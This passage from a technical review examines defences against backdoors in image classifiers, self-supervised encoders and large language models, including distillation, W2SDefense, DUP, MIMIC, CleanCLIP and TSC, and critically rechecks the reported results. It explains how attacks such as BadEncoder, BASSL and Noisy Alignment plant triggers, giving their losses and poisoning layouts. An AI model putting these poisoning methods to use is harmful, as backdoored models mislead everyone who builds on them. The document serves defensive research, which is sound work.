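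The choice of $\beta$ is a bigger concern, because Li and colleagues set it separately for each attack. A real defender couldn't do this because they can't measure ASR. Li and colleagues do offer a rule that needs only clean data, which is to raise $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. Larger values weakened the backdoor further, but at 50,000 the model lost more than half its accuracy. If they used ASR to choose the values in the table, a defender following the rule would probably get somewhat worse results.

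### What the teacher contributes and what the distillation adds

The teacher is itself a fine-tuned copy, so the fine-tuning column shows roughly how much of the backdoor it still has. Against the clean-label patch, the teacher's ASR was about 75%, but the student trained to imitate it ended with an ASR of 9%, so the student cannot have copied the teacher faithfully.

Li and colleagues tried other teacher-student pairings. ASR fell only slightly when the teacher was the untouched backdoored model and the student was the fine-tuned copy, but it fell sharply when both were fine-tuned copies. The teacher therefore has to be at least partly repaired, while the student can be either the backdoored model or a fine-tuned copy.

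They also trained five teachers of different sizes from scratch on the 5% clean set, which guarantees that these teachers have no backdoor. The teachers reached only 61% to 65% accuracy. Against BadNets, their students had ASRs between 2.95% and 4.68%, hardly better than the 4.77% with a fine-tuned teacher, and were 2 to 7 points less accurate. So in this case little of the residual ASR can have come from the teacher. It may come from the student's own starting weights or from ordinary mistakes. At 81% accuracy, evenly spread mistakes alone would give an ASR of about 2%.

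The choice of what the student matches turned out to be just as important. When Li and colleagues made the student match the teacher's raw activations channel by channel, the BadNets ASR stayed at 98.44%, far above the 17.18% after fine-tuning without a teacher. A plausible reason is that the teacher is a lightly altered copy of the student, so their channels already agree closely and matching each one keeps the student near its backdoored starting point. An attention map fixes only the total activity at each position, so the student can still redistribute that activity among its channels.

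Li and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that backdoor neurons receive gradients through the attention map even when clean images don't activate them. The formula rules this out for a completely silent neuron, since the derivative of $F^2$ is $2F$, which is zero when $F$ is zero. Any effect on such a neuron has to come from changes in earlier layers. The argument can still hold for neurons that clean images activate weakly.

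Part of the benefit may come from disrupting the model. In one run, clean accuracy dropped from 85.86% to 47.25% after the first epoch of NAD, with ASR at 1.36%. By the fifth epoch, accuracy was back to 81.55% and ASR was 4.21%. The student had evidently moved far from the attacker's weights before it recovered. A control run with an equally large but uninformative disturbance would show how much the attention maps add.

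The same runs give an accidental estimate of chance variation. Li and colleagues compared maps that sum over the channels with maps that average over them. The two losses are mathematically identical, because averaging only divides the map by $C$ and scaling to length 1 cancels the division. Yet without squaring, averaging ended at an ASR of 12.28% and summing at 6.89%, a gap of 5 points that is noise unless the code departs from the formula.

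### Changing what the student matches or where it starts

NAD compares each of the student's maps only with the teacher's map from the same depth. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also uses the relations between maps of different orders (roughly, maps from different depths). The method represents these relations as a graph for each network and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's graph, because a student could match each map fairly well and still pass information between layers in the way the backdoor requires.

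Xia and colleagues report an ASR reduction over NAD of "up to 94.85%" and a gain in clean accuracy of up to 3.23% across six attacks. Both figures are from the most favourable cases, and the first is ambiguous. If it means percentage points, NAD must have failed almost completely against that attack, which never happened in Li and colleagues' own tests. If it means a relative reduction, it could describe a fall from 4% to 0.2%, which matters much less.

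A defender can also start the student from fresh weights, so that the backdoor can enter only through what the student copies from the teacher. Matching a teacher's outputs or features doesn't require labels, and unlabelled images are easier to collect than labelled ones, although they must still be free of the trigger. But a student with fresh weights has to learn the whole task from whatever data the defender has. Han and colleagues, working with encoders, got the best balance by first training the student briefly on clean data. Of the six losses they compared, those based on attention did best.

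### A small clean teacher for a large language model

Updating every weight in a large language model takes a lot of compute, so many users adapt one with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. A backdoor in the frozen weights often survives this. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence, W2SDefense, that keeps LoRA's low compute requirements but adds a teacher model.

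The teacher is BERT, an older language model with 110 million parameters. The defender downloads it from its official source and trains all of its weights on clean examples of the task. The student is the suspect model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only its LoRA matrices change. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(q_S,\,y\big) + \beta\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(T)\,\|\,q_S(T)\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{mean}\big(\|h_S - h_T\|^2\big)$$

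The first two terms come from ordinary distillation. One trains the student on the correct labels, and the other trains it to match the teacher's outputs. The third compares $h_S$ and $h_T$, the final-layer features of the student and teacher. BERT's feature vectors are shorter than the student's, so the teacher has an extra linear layer that brings them to the same length.

Zhao and colleagues tested LLaMA3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. When the trigger was the rare string "mn", LoRA tuning on clean data left ASRs of 93% to 100%, while W2SDefense left 2% to 7%. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, LoRA left 83% to 100% and W2SDefense about 10%. Clean accuracy under W2SDefense stayed within 2.4 points of LoRA's. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning against "mn", which left an ASR of 7% on LLaMA3 but 81% on Qwen2.5.

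The SST-2 results for a third attack, which uses a sentence structure as its trigger, provide little evidence about distillation. The poisoned models all started with ASRs above 90%. LoRA tuning alone reduced this attack's ASR to between 17% and 25%, and W2SDefense reduced it only to between 14% and 17%. Some of the remaining ASR may be ordinary error, because the attack rewrites every sentence, which can make its sentiment harder to recognise. Testing a never-poisoned model on the same sentences would show how much.

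The defence was weaker on AG's News, where the model sorts articles into four topics. The sentence-structure attack still had an ASR of 37.60% on LLaMA3 and 46.80% on Vicuna, and the fixed-sentence attack still had 32.80% on Vicuna. In a separate test on SST-2, with the prompt itself as the trigger, the ASR on Qwen2.5 was still 33.66%.

Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the loss to see which mattered. These are the ASRs, in per cent, for the fixed-sentence trigger on SST-2.

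| Terms in the loss | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 99.89 | 90.21 | 83.06 |
| Correct labels and teacher's outputs | 84.27 | 91.20 | 68.54 |
| Correct labels and teacher's features | 5.39 | 5.83 | 32.56 |
| All three | 9.13 | 10.89 | 10.89 |

Matching the outputs of a clean teacher did little by itself. Both models already classify clean sentences well, so their outputs agree before training begins and the output-matching loss gives the student little reason to change. Matching features forces the student to rebuild its final layer's representation to fit an unrelated network. The lack of relation between the networks also helps to explain why matching raw activations failed in NAD. NAD's teacher came from the same backdoored weights as the student, so matching its activations was a poor way to move the student away from those weights, whereas BERT's features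 have no connection with the attacker's model.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target, or to find any poisoned input. W2SDefense does require access to the student's weights, a trustworthy small model and a clean labelled training set for the task, which for AG's News had 8,000 articles. A defender who meets these requirements already has a clean classifier in the teacher, so repairing the large model is worthwhile only if it does the task noticeably better than BERT. The case for repairing it is stronger for tasks that small models do badly. On a set of mathematics problems, W2SDefense cut the ASR of Qwen2.5 from 90.14% to 3.10%, while accuracy fell from 47.19% to 46.24%.

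### Pushing the student away from the teacher

A defender without a clean teacher can instead use the backdoored model as the teacher and train a student to disagree with it on inputs that seem to contain a trigger. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a copy of the teacher with added LoRA matrices as the student.

A detector has to find those inputs first. For an input $x$, it takes the features $f_i(x)$ at layer $i$ and measures how far they lie from the average $c_i$ of clean inputs:

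$$M_i(x) = \sqrt{\big(f_i(x)-c_i\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,\big(f_i(x)-c_i\big)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes how clean features normally vary, so a deviation in an unusual direction adds more to the distance. The detector uses the three layers that best separate the classes on clean data. It combines this distance with a measure of how the features change from one layer to the next, because a trigger tends to push them all in a single direction. The defender sets the threshold so that the detector flags about 5% of clean inputs.

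Write $x'$ for a flagged input and $x$ for a clean one. The student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_S(x')\,\|\,q_T(x')\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(q_S(x),\,y\big)$$

Because of the minus sign, training increases the divergence between student and teacher, whereas ordinary distillation reduces it. Hu and colleagues found that removing the cross-entropy term gave an ASR of zero but a useless classifier, while removing the divergence term left the backdoor almost unchanged.

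The DUP evaluation covered four attacks on each of four models, including 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Qwen. On SST-2, the residual ASR was between 0% and 5.81%, and clean accuracy was between 83.53% and 91.98%. The results table has no row for the undefended models, so it doesn't show how much DUP reduced accuracy. On BERT, DUP reduced the ASR of an attack with a sentence-structure trigger to 5.48%, even though its detector missed 44% of the inputs with that trigger.

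Some of these results look too good. With a fixed-sentence trigger, the repaired Qwen had an ASR of 0.00% but a clean accuracy of only 83.53%. A classifier that misclassifies one ordinary review in six would normally give a few triggered reviews the target label by mistake. Either the repaired model seldom predicts the target class, or the trigger now pushes it towards the opposite class. In the second case, the trigger still controls the output, though not as the attacker intended. Clean accuracy for each class would show which happened.

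The loss also suits a two-class task better than one with more classes. With two classes, a student that moves away from the teacher's wrong answer must move toward the right one. With more classes, the divergence is greatest when the student puts all its probability on the class that the teacher considers least likely, whatever the true label is. ASR would fall, but the model might still misclassify the triggered input. The conference paper's repair results all come from SST-2, which has two classes, so they don't test this possibility.

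DUP works without a clean teacher or the original training data, but it needs examples of the attack. Its detector works on inputs that arrive while the model is in use, so the defender can't repair a downloaded model until the attacker has used the trigger. Rare attacks would also be hard to learn from. On average, the detector catches about 94% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5.9% of clean ones. If one input in a thousand has a trigger, 100,000 inputs would produce about 94 correct flags and 5,900 false ones. Training on the flagged inputs would mostly push the student away from correct answers. A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more attacks.

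Hu and colleagues also tested an attack that trains the model to give triggered inputs features similar to those of clean ones. On BERT, the residual ASR rose from 5.81% to 12.28% for a trigger based on writing style and from 1.64% to 3.51% for a rare-word trigger. They call the decline in the defence's effectiveness slight, though the residual ASR more than doubled in both cases.

### When distillation fails

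NAD's record against later attacks is uneven. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a baseline for a defence that adds a shallow side branch to a network before training. The backdoor is easier to learn than the real task, so the branch learns it, and the defender deletes the branch after training. The table gives average clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent.

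| Dataset and number of attacks | Undefended | NAD | Decoy shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten | 94.50, 94.54 | 88.64, 10.31 | 93.44, 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100, five | 75.22, 96.18 | 64.79, 1.42 | 74.36, 0.01 |
| German traffic signs, seven | 96.90, 91.29 | 94.53, 2.70 | 96.14, 0.07 |

The decoy clearly did better, but it works during training, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. Among the defences that work on a finished model, fine-pruning left an average ASR of 20.63% on CIFAR-10, twice as much as NAD did.

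Three attacks account for most of NAD's CIFAR-10 average. NAD left attack success below 4% for seven of the attacks, but at 27.01% for DUBA, 29.23% for PCBA and 32.84% for Narcissus. DUBA hides its trigger in both the pixels and the frequencies of an image, while PCBA and Narcissus are clean-label attacks. Clean labels alone can't explain the high rates, because NAD reduced two older clean-label attacks to below 4%. The dataset and network also matter, since DUBA fell to 3.81% on traffic signs with a smaller network.

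A shortage of clean data can leave more of the backdoor in place and reduce the model's accuracy. When Li and colleagues used 1% of the training data instead of 5%, average residual attack success rose from 7.22% to 35.93%. Even with 5%, accuracy can fall sharply when there are many classes. For CIFAR-100, 5% is only 25 images per class, and NAD lowered accuracy by more than 10 points in Zhu, Wang and colleagues' experiments.

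Training for too long can also bring the backdoor back. When Li and colleagues ran NAD for 20 epochs, the student began to overfit to the teacher, which still had part of the backdoor. They recommend stopping when accuracy on held-out clean images stops improving, which happened after about five epochs. This worked in their tests, but clean accuracy doesn't show whether ASR is rising, so the defender has to assume that ASR starts to rise at about the time clean accuracy stops improving. Running the whole procedure for five rounds didn't lower ASR, and in some cases raised it by 2 points.

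An attacker who expects distillation can build a backdoor that passes to the student. Li and colleagues tested only a mild informed attack, moving the patch to the centre of the image, where a clean model's attention usually lies. NAD still reduced ASR to 4–6%. They did not try training the backdoored model to produce normal attention maps when the trigger is present, which would be a much harder test.

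The repairs made by W2SDefense and DUP are also easy to undo. Both train only the LoRA matrices, so the original weights still contain the backdoor. If a later user removes those matrices, or replaces them with a set trained for another task, the model loses its protection.

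## Self-supervised models and self-supervised defences

Neural Attention Distillation repairs a trained classifier. A self-supervised encoder has no classes, so an attacker has to link the trigger to features instead of a label.

### How a backdoor sits in an encoder

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, describe an attack for someone who trains an encoder, or who takes a clean one, alters it and publishes it again. The attacker needs a set of unlabelled images and one reference photograph $r$ of the target class, such as a priority sign found on the web. Write $g$ for the clean encoder, $g'$ for the backdoored copy and $s$ for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. The attacker trains $g'$ to minimise

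$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\; s\big(g'(x\odot\Delta),\,g'(r)\big)\;-\;\lambda_1\, s\big(g'(r),\,g(r)\big)\;-\;\lambda_2\,\underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\; s\big(g'(x),\,g(x)\big)$$

The first term gives every image with the trigger features like those of the priority sign. The second keeps the priority sign's features unchanged, so that a classifier still recognises it. The third does the same for clean images, which preserves accuracy. Any classifier a developer builds on these features inherits the backdoor, although the attacker never altered the developer's data.

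Jia's team trained encoders on CIFAR-10 and used them to build classifiers for German traffic signs, STL10 photographs and SVHN house numbers. The trigger was a white square that covered about a tenth of the image. The attack success rate was between 98.64% and 99.73%, and one encoder could carry backdoors for all three tasks at once. The attack also worked on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions. Neural Cleanse didn't detect the backdoor in the finished classifiers, which had anomaly scores between 1.25 and 1.94, below its threshold of 2.

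Because an encoder assigns no classes, researchers measure ASR on a downstream classifier built from its features, so the result depends on both the classifier and the encoder. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks as the reference for STL10. The first gave an ASR of 99.73%, but the second gave 11.64% and the third 0.23%, because the classifier misclassified those two photographs. A classifier that ignored the trigger would have had an ASR of 7% or 8%, since trucks are a tenth of the test images and it would have recognised most of them. In the 0.23% case, the trigger must therefore have pushed even real trucks into some other class, so the encoder was still harmful despite the low ASR.

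BASSL, an attack by Saha and colleagues from 2022, suits an attacker who can only add images to the data on which someone else trains an encoder. It exploits contrastive learning. SimCLR, a common contrastive method, takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each, mainly by random cropping. If copies $i$ and $j$ come from the same image and produce outputs $z_i$ and $z_j$, their loss is

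$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_i,z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(s(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)}$$

The sum covers the other $2N-1$ copies, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss is low when $z_i$ is much closer to $z_j$ than to the rest. The BASSL attacker pastes the patch onto real priority signs and publishes them. When one crop contains the patch and the other contains only the sign, training draws the two crops' features together without using any labels.

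### Distilling a backdoored encoder

Han and colleagues tested distillation against both attacks, after raising BASSL's poisoning rate above its default to make that attack effective. They used the same four datasets as Jia's team, with CIFAR-10 for pre-training, and gave the defender 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. They made the teacher by repairing the backdoored encoder with fine-tuning, fine-pruning, ANP or MOTH. ANP removes neurons that react strongly to small disturbances, and MOTH reconstructs a trigger and trains the encoder to ignore it. The student was the backdoored encoder, a new encoder with random weights, or a new encoder "warmed up" by contrastive training on the clean images.

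The table gives the results for BadEncoder with a fine-tuned teacher. Each cell shows ASR, then clean accuracy, in per cent. The first row comes from Jia and colleagues, who tested the same trigger on a never-poisoned encoder. The undefended results in the two papers agree to two decimal places on all three tasks, so Han's team probably reused either the encoders or the figures, which makes the first row a suitable control.

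| Encoder | Traffic signs | STL10 | House numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 2.79, 81.84 | 10.38, 76.14 | 37.53, 58.50 | 16.90, 72.16 |
| Undefended | 98.64, 82.27 | 99.73, 76.18 | 99.14, 69.32 | 99.17, 75.92 |
| Fine-tuned teacher alone | 5.23, 78.25 | 22.51, 68.86 | 37.06, 56.99 | 21.60, 68.03 |
| Backdoored student | 6.44, 76.82 | 24.37, 71.92 | 51.71, 59.98 | 27.51, 69.57 |
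| Warmed-up student | 5.06, 75.36 | 12.23, 67.16 | 28.53, 63.92 | 15.27, 68.81 |
| Untrained student | 5.63, 70.64 | 11.88, 69.10 | 34.95, 70.93 | 17.49, 70.22 |

Distilling into the backdoored encoder, as Neural Attention Distillation does, left a slightly higher ASR than fine-tuning alone, whereas in Li and colleagues' classifiers distillation removed most of the ASR that remained after fine-tuning. The two new students had a lower ASR than the teacher, which suggests that the backdoored student's residual ASR came largely from its own starting weights.

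BASSL was weaker to begin with, at an average ASR of 62.01%. With the same teacher, the residual ASR was 9.33% for the backdoored student, 8.87% for the warmed-up one and 5.90% for the untrained one. Accuracy fell from 72.83% to about 70% in each case.

The paper's headline seems to combine figures for different sets of attacks. In these results, with both attacks included in every figure, ASR fell from 80.59% to 18.42% with the backdoored student, 12.07% with the warmed-up student and 11.69% with the untrained one. Accuracy fell from 74.37% to about 70% with all three.

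Han and colleagues recommend the warmed-up student because it had the best balanced score averaged over all four teachers. But with the fine-tuned teacher, the untrained student was slightly better on both ASR and accuracy. Warming up helped when the teacher was poor. When MOTH supplied the teacher against BadEncoder, the untrained student classified only 19.46% of traffic signs correctly, while the warmed-up student classified 55.62% correctly. A defender with a good teacher may therefore gain little from warming up the student.

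The case for using fine-tuning to make the teacher is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports that, when tested alone against BadEncoder, the fine-tuned teacher had an average ASR of 21.60% and the fine-pruned one 29.51%. But the three results behind the second figure average 24.51%, so the gap is about 3 points, not 8. After distillation into a warmed-up student, the average ASR was almost the same with either teacher.

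Small differences in this study deserve little weight in any case, because someone probably copied some of the figures into the wrong place. Three pairs of results for different teacher-student combinations are identical to the second decimal in both accuracy and ASR, which would hardly ever happen in independent runs. For instance, the untrained student's traffic-sign result in the table above also appears as the result for a warmed-up student with a fine-pruned teacher.

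The comparison of six losses used the fine-tuned teacher and the warmed-up student. Averaged over both attacks, matching attention maps, as Neural Attention Distillation does, gave an ASR of 12.07% and an accuracy of 69.51%. FitNets, which matches features directly, gave 13.93% and 69.46%. A second attention-based loss, AFD, had a lower ASR of 11.18%, but its accuracy was only 49.22%. The results therefore slightly favour one attention loss but don't show that attention-based losses are better in general.

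FitNets, which matches raw activations, worked almost as well with a new student as matching attention maps did. Matching raw activations had failed in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the student was backdoored. The choice of loss therefore seems to matter less when the student does not start from the attacker's weights.

### How much of the residual is a backdoor

The average residual of 15.27% was below the never-poisoned encoder's average of 16.90%, so it does not by itself show that the defence was only partly successful. Han and colleagues' formula includes images of the target class, so on STL10 even an inaccurate classifier with no backdoor would score 10% if it chose each class equally often. Jia and colleagues' never-poisoned encoder scored 10.38%, very close to that floor.

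The warmed-up student's 12.23% and the untrained student's 11.88% are about 2 points above that floor, while the backdoored student's 24.37% is about 14 points above it. Only this excess might come from the backdoor. If each model recognises patched trucks as often as it recognises clean images in general, the ASR on the other nine classes was about 6% for the two new students, 19% for the backdoored student and 3% for the never-poisoned encoder. Part of the gap between the new students and the never-poisoned encoder arises because the new students make more ordinary mistakes.

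House numbers gave the highest residuals, which Han and colleagues attribute to the distracting digits that often appear beside the digit to be read. The control suggests a simpler explanation, because a never-poisoned encoder already assigned 37.53% of triggered images to the target class, the digit one. One is the most common class, but it makes up only about a fifth of the test images, so class size can't explain all of that. The white square may also make a digit look like a one to a weak classifier. The two new students were below the control, while the backdoored student was 14 points above it.

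On traffic signs, the residual attack success rates of 5% to 6% are about twice the control's 2.79%. Priority signs make up about 5% of the test images, so much of the residual could be correct answers if the distilled models recognised patched priority signs better than the control did.

On this reading, a student with new weights lost most or all of the backdoor, while one that started from the attacker's weights kept a noticeable part. The comparison is still imperfect because nobody distilled the never-poisoned encoder.

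The control also changes how much the defence appears to reduce accuracy. Planting the backdoor raised accuracy on house numbers from 58.50% to 69.32%, perhaps because the additional training improved features that had suited that dataset poorly. The warmed-up student's average accuracy was 7 points lower than the undefended encoder's, but just over 3 points lower than that of the never-poisoned encoder.

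Han and colleagues also varied the trigger size on STL10 and traffic signs, from 3 to 15 pixels across. They describe the STL10 backdoor as completely removed at sizes up to 10 pixels, but with a 15-pixel trigger the ASR was still 36.27%. That trigger covers more than a fifth of the image, so it would cause many mistakes even in a model without a backdoor, though probably not enough to account for the full 36%.

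The results for small triggers are weak evidence, because the attack may never have worked at those sizes. Jia and colleagues found that BadEncoder needed a trigger at least 10 pixels across on traffic signs, and 5 on STL10, to work well. Han and colleagues plotted ASR after distillation but not before, so a low value at 3 pixels could reflect a good defence or a failed attack.

Deeper encoders gave lower residuals. The backdoored student's ASR on STL10 was 24.37% with 18 layers, 10.05% with 34 and 12.27% with 50, and the last two are near the floor. Han and colleagues suggest that more layers give the distillation loss more places to act. If so, even a student that starts from the attacker's weights can lose nearly all of the backdoor, but one encoder of each size is too few to establish the pattern. Changing the contrastive method made little difference on the 18-layer network, where residuals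 ranged from 22.95% to 26.83%.

### Why other distillation results look stronger

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, distilled an encoder and got an ASR below 1%. Their main contribution is a stronger way to poison unlabelled data. They compare the features $v$ of a triggered image with the features $u$ of a target-class image, scaled to length 1. If $\alpha$ is the part of $v$ that points along $u$, and $v_\perp$ is the part at right angles to it, then

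$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

An attacker can increase the similarity by raising $\alpha$ or by shrinking $v_\perp$, which contains the image's other features, such as those of a stop sign. BASSL puts the patch only on priority signs, so training does little to make the encoder ignore a stop sign that carries the patch.

In Noisy Alignment, the attacker places a priority sign and an image of something else carrying the trigger patch side by side in one picture. When training takes one random crop from each half, it treats the crops as two views of the same thing and draws their features together. According to a proof in the paper, the best layout uses two images of equal size with no gap between them and puts the patch in the middle of its half. With 0.5% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate on ImageNet-100, a 100-class photograph dataset,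 was 64.8% to 97.1% across four self-supervised methods, compared with 33.9% to 70.2% for BASSL.

As a defence, Chen and colleagues distilled the model with CompRess, which needs no labels, using 5%, 10% or 25% of the data as the clean set. The attack success rate fell below 1%, but they report a significant loss of clean accuracy.

Much of the gap between this result and Han and colleagues' 15% comes from the datasets. On 100 equally sized classes, a classifier that ignores the trigger has an ASR of about 1%, even if it is very inaccurate. The results of below 1% on ImageNet-100 and about 12% on STL10 are both close to what their classifiers would give without a backdoor. The 15% average also includes a house-number dataset, where the ASR without a backdoor appears to be far higher.

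The experiments differ in other ways that could matter. CompRess normally trains a new student, which would make it comparable with Han and colleagues' untrained student rather than their backdoored one. The clean set was also larger, at about 6,500 images (5% of ImageNet-100) compared with 2,500 (5% of CIFAR-10). BadEncoder directly optimises the link between the trigger and the target's features, while data poisoning relies on random crops to create it. Separating these effects would require running both attacks on one dataset, applying the same distillation and including an encoder that was never poisoned.

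Several of the researchers behind the encoder study later proposed a method called MIMIC. In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuning a teacher on a small clean set makes the encoder forget useful features and still leaves part of the backdoor. MIMIC therefore uses the backdoored encoder itself as the teacher and starts the student from random weights. The student learns to match the teacher's final features and attention maps on clean images, while also training with a contrastive loss.

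MIMIC weights the attention maps by how much information each layer's output shares with the final features (their mutual information). The researchers prove that this mutual information can't decrease from one layer to the next, and conclude that most of the encoder's useful knowledge is in the last layer. But the same result holds for triggered images in any network where each layer depends only on the one before, so the proof doesn't distinguish useful knowledge from the backdoor.

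The measured mutual information rose through the layers for clean images and stayed negligible for triggered ones. BadEncoder would produce this pattern wherever the backdoor was, because it gives all triggered images nearly the same features, and a quantity that hardly varies can share little information with anything else. A better explanation for MIMIC's protection is that the student starts without a backdoor and sees the teacher respond only to clean images.

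Han, Sun and colleagues report that MIMIC significantly reduced ASR with less than 5% of the data and outperformed seven other defences. Its choice of teacher plausibly helps, because the fine-tuned teacher in the earlier study had lost 8 points of accuracy before distillation began. But MIMIC's teacher keeps the whole backdoor, so the defence depends entirely on nothing in the clean set activating that backdoor.

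### Learning features before labels

Self-supervised learning can also be used as a defence. Huang and colleagues proposed decoupling-based defence in 2022 for training a classifier on data that may be poisoned. The defender first trains an encoder by contrastive learning, without labels, then freezes it and uses the labels to train a classifier on its features. Examples with a high loss are suspicious, so the defender discards their labels, keeps their images as unlabelled data and fine-tunes the whole model.

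The method assumes that the backdoor enters through wrong labels. In the traffic-sign example, the poisoned images are patched stop signs labelled "priority sign". An encoder trained without labels should give these images features close to those of other stop signs, since they look alike. The label "priority sign" is then hard to fit from those features, so the classifier's loss on the poisoned images is high. Ordinary training would adjust the features to fit the wrong label.

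BASSL and Noisy Alignment undermine the assumption that feature learning is safe, because they create the link while the encoder is learning features. The later filtering is unlikely to help. BASSL's poisoned images are real priority signs with correct labels, so their loss should be low and the defender would keep them as trustworthy.

Chen and colleagues didn't test decoupling itself, but they trained models on BASSL's poisoned data with and without labels. On ImageNet-100, ordinary supervised training gave an ASR of 24.8%. Self-supervised training followed by a classifier on the frozen encoder, which corresponds to the first two steps of decoupling, gave between 33.9% and 70.2%. On CIFAR-10, supervised training gave the higher ASR, 80.9%, compared with between 40.1% and 69.2% for self-supervised training. Even 40.1% is far above the 10% floor, so decoupling can't be relied on when the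 attacker may have prepared for self-supervised training.

The defender can disrupt these attacks by disabling or restricting the random cropping they rely on. When Chen and colleagues turned cropping off, Noisy Alignment's ASR fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 66.1% to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 80% of the image reduced ASR to 0.5% and accuracy to 42.9%. Accuracy falls because contrastive learning relies heavily on random cropping to teach the encoder to recognise an object from its parts.

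### Re-training with a self-supervised loss

CleanCLIP, published by Bansal and colleagues in 2023, repairs a finished image-text model. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a photograph and its caption get similar features. An attacker can poison it by pairing patched photographs of many things with captions about the target, such as "a photo of a priority sign". CleanCLIP fine-tunes the model on clean pairs with additional losses:

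$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image-text}} + \lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}\big)$$

The first term is CLIP's standard loss. The second pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image, and the third does the same for two versions of the same caption. This is meant to make each encoder learn more from its own kind of data, so that the image encoder depends less on which captions accompanied a patch.

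CleanCLIP assumes that the defender has clean image-text pairs and that the backdoor depends on the connection between patch and caption. The second assumption fits attacks that poison captions, such as Chen and colleagues' version of Noisy Alignment for CLIP, in which 250 patched images with target captions among 50,000 pairs were enough for an ASR of 100%. That assumption fits BadEncoder less well, because BadEncoder links the patch to the features of another image and doesn't involve captions.

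Peng and colleagues designed their weight-symmetry defence, TSC, to work on both ordinary classifiers and self-supervised encoders. It relies on the order of neurons within a layer being arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing connections changes the order of the network's weights but not its output. Every backdoored network therefore has many copies that behave identically but have very different weights.

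TSC reorders the neurons so that corresponding positions in the original and the copy respond as differently as possible to clean images. It then joins the two sets of weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, with a curve:

$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_{AB} + t^2\,\theta_B$$

The defender trains only the middle weights $\theta_{AB}$, using clean data, so that models along the curve perform well on clean inputs. The models at both ends still have the backdoor. Models between them mix weights that work together only where training on clean data has made them do so, and that training does nothing to preserve the backdoor.

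A model from this part of the curve also loses clean accuracy. TSC therefore reorders its neurons to match the original model's, trains a second curve between the two models and takes a model from that curve. Peng and colleagues do this three times with $t=0.4$ for classifiers and twice with $t=0.25$ for encoders. The smaller $t$ keeps the result closer to the original. The curve is trained with a loss suited to the model, so an encoder needs no labels.

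TSC comes with a theorem showing that reordering the neurons raises an upper bound on the loss for triggered inputs along the curve. This does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears, because the actual loss could remain well below that bound, so the case for TSC rests on the experiments.

Peng and colleagues tested it on publicly available encoders with BadEncoder backdoors. The table compares it with mode connectivity repair, which also trains a curve on clean data but joins the backdoored model to a slightly fine-tuned version of itself. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy, as percentages. The first three rows are for encoders trained on CIFAR-10, and the last two are for CLIP with a classifier trained on its features.

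| Task | Undefended | Mode connectivity repair | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 99.65, 76.74 | 7.92, 74.93 | 4.44, 71.11 |
| Traffic signs | 98.79, 81.12 | 0.54, 75.51 | 1.68, 77.57 |
| House numbers | 98.71, 63.12 | 65.58, 57.35 | 10.26, 64.13 |
| CLIP, STL10 | 99.33, 97.07 | 99.86, 96.43 | 0.67, 94.15 |
| CLIP, food photographs | 97.91, 72.58 | 96.62, 72.36 | 1.04, 69.33 |

On STL10, TSC seems to have only a small advantage in ASR over distillation with a warmed-up student, though its accuracy was 4 points higher. TSC's ASR was 4.44% and the distilled student's was 12.23%, but Peng and colleagues appear to leave out images of the target class. Measured that way, the student's ASR would be about 6%.

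TSC preserved accuracy less well elsewhere. On encoders trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, it reduced ASR to between 3.11% and 6.47% but lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points. Supervised classifiers lost up to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on ImageNet-100.

TSC assumes that the defender has clean data, can repeat the original training procedure and has a standard network whose backdoor is in the weights. For CLIP, the clean data was all of MS-COCO, about 120,000 photographs with five captions each. That is a small fraction of the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP, but far more than the few thousand images that are enough for a small encoder.

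Mode connectivity repair had the same clean pairs as TSC but still left an ASR of at least 96% on every CLIP task. So training on clean image-text pairs doesn't by itself remove BadEncoder when the model stays close to the attacker's weights. This is also relevant to CleanCLIP, whose additional losses might move the image encoder further but still use only clean images.

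## Re-training on clean data

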